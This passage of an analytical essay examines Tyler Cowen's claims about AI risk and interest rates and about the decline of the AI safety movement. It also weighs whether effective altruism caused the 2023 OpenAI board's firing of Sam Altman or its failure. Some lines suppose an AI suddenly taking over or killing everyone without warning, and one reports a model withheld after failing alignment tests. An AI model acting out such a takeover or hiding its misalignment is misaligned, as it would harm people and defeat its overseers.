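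The argument is also a problem for Cowen's optimism. Rapid growth raises real rates too, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. In the essay's main model, raising the chance that transformative AI is unaligned from zero to 100 percent moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. Low rates are therefore about as much evidence against an AI boom as against an AI catastrophe. Cowen expected AI to overturn "most of our apple carts", so he did not fully accept the market's apparent forecast.

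The formula has exceptions. A disaster that leaves survivors can lower interest rates, because people save more to prepare for it. In a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The safe interest rate nevertheless falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. If Maresca is right, Cowen's indicator, risk premiums, was better than interest rates for detecting transformative AI, though the excerpted results concern automation, not extinction.

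### Why a pessimist might not trade

Cowen wrote that when he asks pessimists whether they have adjusted their investments to fit their beliefs, they almost always say no. He suggested betting on volatility and against the stock market, assuming that prices would fall for a while before the end.

One exception is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has written publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. Chow and colleagues recommend this trade to people who expect transformative AI soon. They consider share prices a poor signal because success with AI could push them up while fear of extinction pushed them down.

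Suppose an investor is right about the 2 percent yearly risk and everyone else thinks it is zero. If the others came to agree, real rates would rise by about 2 points, and a fund of long-term bonds that loses about 20 percent of its value per point would fall by roughly 40 percent. If the investor had bet against the fund, they would make a lot of money. But the bet works only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. It pays nothing if AI kills everyone without warning, and if rates fall first, the investor may run out of money and have to close the position.

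Chow and colleagues accept both problems but do not think they excuse every pessimist from betting. Someone who refuses the bet because the market will never have time to react has to expect a very sudden takeover and also doubt that investors would see it coming. Yudkowsky may hold both views, but Cowen's challenge is much stronger against someone who expects years of growing alarm.

The case for borrowing does not depend on other investors changing their minds. In the essay's example, someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay $5. With a 2 percent risk, the expected repayment on $100 is $98. An ordinary borrower who pays more than 2 points above the government's rate would lose that advantage, so a fairly worried person could sensibly leave their finances alone. They could also act on their beliefs by funding AI safety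 research or working on it, as many effective altruists did. Cowen mentioned giving money away as an alternative to trading.

### Did the AI safety movement die?

Cowen's May 2024 column on the death of the AI safety movement, which Financial Advisor (2024) printed in full, cited changes among prominent thinkers as well as the Senate's plans and the calm markets. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the 2023 petition for a pause, had published a model in which AI adds only modestly to world GDP. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped spread the idea of existential risk, had written a more optimistic book, and his institute at Oxford had closed.

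This is weak evidence, because Cowen thought Acemoglu's model underestimated AI, and a forecast of slow growth does not imply that AI is safe. According to Jones, a 2023 paper by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman shows that delaying a transformative technology can be best when the damage is partly irreversible. Cowen said he did not know why Bostrom's institute had closed.

Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that AI safety work would continue in government and in companies, but that "AI safetyism", as an intellectual movement, had peaked. This claim about the movement's influence is easier to defend than a claim that the movement had died.

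Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #65*, put off a full answer until he had dealt with the Senate's report. He first responded that "rarely has timing of attempted inception of such a claim been worse." He had just covered the departures from OpenAI's safety staff, which had put the company's commitment to safety in the news. He added that Cowen had told him he was not retracting anything.

The movement was still active two years later. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the AI race, and warns that the movement may not get what it wants without a broader base of support.

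Washington had changed more by then than Cowen expected. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much like the California proposal Cowen criticised in 2024.

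OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is better evidence that safety work continued, as Cowen expected, than that the movement had influence, since a company can hold back a faulty product without pressure from campaigners.

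The bills and the auditors are harder to reconcile with Cowen's claim that the movement was dead, although politicians may have been reacting to AI itself as much as to campaigners. He was more accurate about the movement's central demand. By early December 2026, none of the three bills was law, the companies' commitments to the White House were voluntary, and OpenAI had released a successor to the model it shelved.

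## Did effective altruism cause the firing or its failure?

The charge against effective altruism combines three claims. The first is that EA ideas about dangerous AI led the directors to fire Altman. The second is that people from the movement botched the firing because of their habits or inexperience. The third and broadest is that the episode discredits any board that puts a mission ahead of profit. Someone could easily accept the second claim and reject the other two.

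Cowen made none of these claims in his own words. The best-known replies, by Zvi Mowshowitz, Scott Alexander, the journalist Garrison Lovely and the philosopher Toby Ord, respond to the wider argument about the crisis and do not address him. They are relevant to Cowen only where he reports that safety concerns had helped lead to the firing and where he quotes Dent about bad nonprofit boards.

### The directors' reasons

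The Wall Street Journal directly attributed the firing to EA's influence and its view that AI development must slow down, in a subheading to McMillan and Seetharaman's (2023) article *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*. Fortune (2023) linked OpenAI to FTX through EA, but called OpenAI's case "more complicated".

The claim has some support, since the vote to remove Altman would have failed without Toner and McCauley. Toner had co-written an October 2023 paper that contrasted Anthropic's caution with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever recalled a call the weekend after the firing with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging with Anthropic. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive. He also confirmed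 that she had told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

This is good evidence of how Toner weighed the company against its mission once the fight had started. It is weaker evidence of why four people voted to dismiss Altman, because the merger talks came after the vote and she was answering executives who had said the company would collapse without him.

The directors have consistently said they fired Altman over concerns about his honesty. Sutskever testified that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought they should dismiss Altman and had been considering it for at least a year, but it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

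The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that several senior leaders had also complained to the board about Altman that autumn, and that some employees feared he would retaliate. Two anonymous people familiar with the board's thinking described the complaints to the newspaper, which called them a major factor in the decision to fire him.

At the 2026 trial, the former directors gave much the same account under oath. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries raised by senior leaders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati, who had wanted Altman back, testified that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite"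 to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

These accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati and that he had believed her without checking with the other people involved. Altman disputed the substance of the accounts. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed some of the trouble to "misunderstandings".

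Shear and the law firm WilmerHale, who both looked into the firing, also played down safety. Shear asked the directors for their reasons before he became interim chief executive. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quotes his later statement that they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, reported in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

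Safety still mattered indirectly. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She also said the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. McCauley testified that the directors doubted their oversight when the stakes were about to get "a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and Republic World reported that such goals included safe AGI.

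A director who thinks a company might build something catastrophic has more reason to remove a chief executive she cannot trust, so EA may well have made Toner and McCauley less willing to tolerate Altman's behaviour. But Sutskever, who did not belong to the movement, reached the same conclusion, possibly earlier. Cowen's sentence about safety is right only in the weaker sense that fear of advanced AI made a dispute about honesty seem more urgent.

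### The fight over Toner's seat

Shortly after the agreement to bring Altman back, Mowshowitz gave a different account, describing a fight for control of OpenAI that Altman had started. In his telling, Altman used Toner's paper as a pretext to try to push her off the board, which would have let him fill the empty seats with allies. Once Sutskever was willing to vote with the outside directors, Mowshowitz thought, they had to act or let Altman take over. He admitted that he did not know what had motivated them.

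Altman did object to the paper. In an email that the New York Times obtained, he said he had reprimanded Toner because criticism from a director "carries a lot of weight". He also said the paper was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Time later reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that he had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner out immediately. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that he had been "ham-fisted" about it but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

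Sutskever, however, testified that he thought the paper was a strange thing for a director to publish and "not far from obviously inappropriate", and that at one point he supported removing Toner from the board. Time's sources said the episode was one of several that convinced the directors they could not trust Altman, but that it did not set off the firing.

The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before the firing, OpenAI executives discussed in a Slack channel their fear that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". One wrote that the company needed more "independence", meaning distance from EA. Sutskever was in the channel. The pseudonymous writer Gwern inferred that messages like these had finally turned Sutskever against Altman, because they showed the real reason for the campaign against Toner. When another reader asked for a source in the EA Forum's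 *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023), Gwern pointed to an earlier comment that relied on inference from press reports. Sutskever later said that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, which makes it less likely that he suddenly turned against him on 15 November.

If Gwern was even partly right, EA's bad reputation helped cause the crisis by giving executives a reason to want Toner off the board. That would be a different cause from directors acting on EA doctrine.

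A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that the directors, who had a four-to-two majority, could instead have removed Altman from the board but kept him as chief executive, appointed more directors, or publicly backed Toner. Another reader replied that none of this would have stopped Altman from trying again, and that the majority was fragile. Sutskever changed sides three days after the vote, which supports the second reader's claim that the majority was fragile. It also means the directors took their most drastic step without a stable majority.

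### No warning and no explanation

The case against the directors is much stronger on how they carried out the firing. They gave Altman no chance to respond, gave their largest investor almost no notice, and never supported their public accusation with examples. WilmerHale found that they had rushed the decision without a full inquiry and had not expected it to destabilise the company. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with them, thought they had "utterly failed" to communicate. He wrote that even Shear could not get a full explanation from the people who had hired him.

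Sutskever's deposition makes the preparation look worse. In his memo he had named people the directors might want to interview, but he never discussed with the rest of the board whether to follow up, and he did not speak to several of the people himself. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had reported second-hand that Altman misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. By 2025 he realised he did not know whether the model had gone through one. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

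Semafor blamed effective altruism for failings like these. It described the movement as strangely detached from practical expertise and joked that its followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". This criticism has some merit because the movement prizes careful reasoning about large risks, yet the directors apparently had no plan for the obvious risk that Altman would fight back.

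Lovely answered Semafor in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. He agreed that Toner and McCauley had deep EA ties and that the board had bungled the firing. But D'Angelo and Sutskever, two of the four directors behind the firing, each held a senior position at a company worth billions that he had co-founded. Lovely found 87 mentions of Toner on the EA Forum, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo, and no long-time effective altruist he asked considered D'Angelo one of them. He doubted that Toner and McCauley could have made the other two insular. He also noted that Semafor's article discussed Bankman-Fried without disclosing that he had provided $10 million of the outlet's first $25 million in funding.

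Lovely is right that Sutskever and D'Angelo share the blame. Sutskever wrote the memo without checking its second-hand claims, and he thought D'Angelo had most likely asked him to prepare it. Both men joined in a rushed dismissal even though they had experience founding companies. The evidence supports criticizing this board, but it does not connect the board's mistakes to anything specific to EA.

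Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, made a better case against the movement because he considered several years rather than one weekend. In Salter's thread, he wrote that EA had tried to "play politics" with Altman. It gave Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without good reason to trust him, and then mostly avoided criticising OpenAI in public. Toner apologised for mild criticism in an academic paper. The directors then attacked without warning. Dai was unsure whether effective altruists should have played politics better or done less of it. He suggested that they could have kept their distance and criticised OpenAI from outside, or publicly made their support conditional on being free to criticise it.

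Gwern replied that the directors were in a weak position. Altman had helped found OpenAI, recruited its staff, overseen the contracts with Microsoft and voted for every director, so they had only the power he had given them. Gwern added that the directors had for years had good reason to trust Altman, because he had so thoroughly limited his own power. Gwern rejected the label "EA" for the four directors but used it for the sake of argument.

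Gwern's reply explains why the directors were slow to act, but it is a weaker defence of how they acted. People in a weak position have a greater need for publishable evidence and reliable allies. Dai's criticism of EA's support for Altman does not depend on the events of November. It applies mainly to Open Philanthropy and other leaders of the movement, whereas Cowen's comments on EA were about its emphasis on existential risk.

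Some people in the AI safety community were harsher. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dialogue on the Claim* called the whole effort "very incompetent and naive" and feared that officials and companies would stop trusting anyone associated with it. The other participant thought the firing had been good for safety, since the employees most eager to race ahead would move to Microsoft and get stuck in its bureaucracy. Thirty-six hours later, someone added a note that this reasoning now seemed much less plausible.

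Scott Alexander, who counts himself an effective altruist, warned in January 2024 against drawing large lessons from either of the movement's disasters, FTX and OpenAI. After FTX, critics told effective altruists to call out a deceptive chief executive even without conclusive proof, to want strong boards, and to keep quiet until they had good legal advice. After OpenAI, people told them to wait for conclusive proof, beware of strong boards and tell their side at once. Anyone who fully absorbed each lesson would go from one mistake to the opposite one. Alexander admitted that the movement had "screwed up both times" and recommended basing judgements on many cases. An EA Forum commenter objected that he had caricatured the criticism.

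Cowen's warning works well against the general claim that effective altruists cannot run things, because two scandals are a poor sample. It does much less to excuse the directors' specific errors. Even without a theory of boards, it is clear that they should have talked to the witnesses named in their own evidence.

### Mission-driven boards

Critics of OpenAI's structure considered the directors' beliefs irrelevant. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety work connected with EA, concluded that the world should not rely on voluntary governance of this kind. His doubts carry weight because he shared the directors' concern about AI. David Shrier, a professor at Imperial College Business School, called the affair "a colossal failure of governance". He thought OpenAI had grown too fast and become too complex for its directors to oversee.

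Ord had more mixed feelings. Altman had told Bloomberg in June 2023 that the board's power to fire him was important. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Ord said in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. But if the board was powerless, he thought it was probably good that everyone now knew. A safeguard that does not work can be worse than none if governments rely on it. Brando Benifei, one of the negotiators of the European Union's AI Act, argued that the crisis showed the need for regulation. At the time, France, Germany and Italy were backing self-regulation for the makers of the most general models.

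This is partly a reply to Dent, whom Cowen quoted. Dent's theory about the lack of shareholders fits the rushed process fairly well. But Ord described a different failure, in which the directors used their legal power and people with money at stake overruled them. More pressure from shareholders would have made that failure worse.

The episode also does not show that a mission-driven board was wrong to act. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that directors should not accept unreliable information from a chief executive. He was a paid expert for Musk, and his opinions on OpenAI assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported,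 but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so it did not resolve whether the board was right to act.

Toner and McCauley ended up close to Tallinn's position. In a joint article in The Economist in May 2024, they defended the firing but argued that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate AI. The third claim is therefore largely correct about boards like OpenAI's as a last line of defence. It does not count specifically against EA, since any board with the same powers would have faced the same staff and investor.

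### Could any board have won?

If money decided the outcome, the directors' mistakes hardly mattered. The firing derailed the planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Obsolete. The sale would also have brought in money the company needed, according to a commentary in Fortune (2023). If employees together held even a tenth of the company, the average stake among 700 people would have been about $12 million. Few of them would have risked that much over an accusation the directors made without giving examples.

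Microsoft gave them somewhere to go and also had a say in what came next. After Nadella testified, ABC7 News carried a comment that he had been "instrumental" in Altman's reinstatement and in choosing the new board. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Musk's lawyer showed the court texts that Altman, Nadella and Taylor, the board's future chairman, had exchanged that weekend, and asked whether the nonprofit could really appoint and fire executives.

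But some employees had motives other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter for Altman's return because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected less concern for safety. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner has said that employees were also afraid of Altman. In their letter, the staff also complained about the lack of an explanation, which the directors could have given.

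Murati's role is the best reason to doubt that any other board would also have lost. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet within days she was working to bring him back. A board that had secured her support, or published even a few of her screenshots, would have had a much better chance of keeping some of the staff. The directors kept their plans secret because they feared Altman would stop them. Sutskever thought that if Altman had known about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Secrecy may have been necessary until the vote, but it was a poor strategy afterwards.

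The explanation based on money is therefore stronger than the one based on EA, but it does not show that the board was bound to lose. Because of staff equity and Microsoft's offer, employees risked little by joining a revolt and stood to lose money by resisting it. The board also stayed silent, so undecided employees had little reason to hold back. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

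The directors won some concessions in the settlement, which kept Altman off the board at first and led to the WilmerHale review. When the review ended in March 2024, less than four months later, OpenAI gave Altman back his seat and appointed three new directors, none with a known significant connection to EA.
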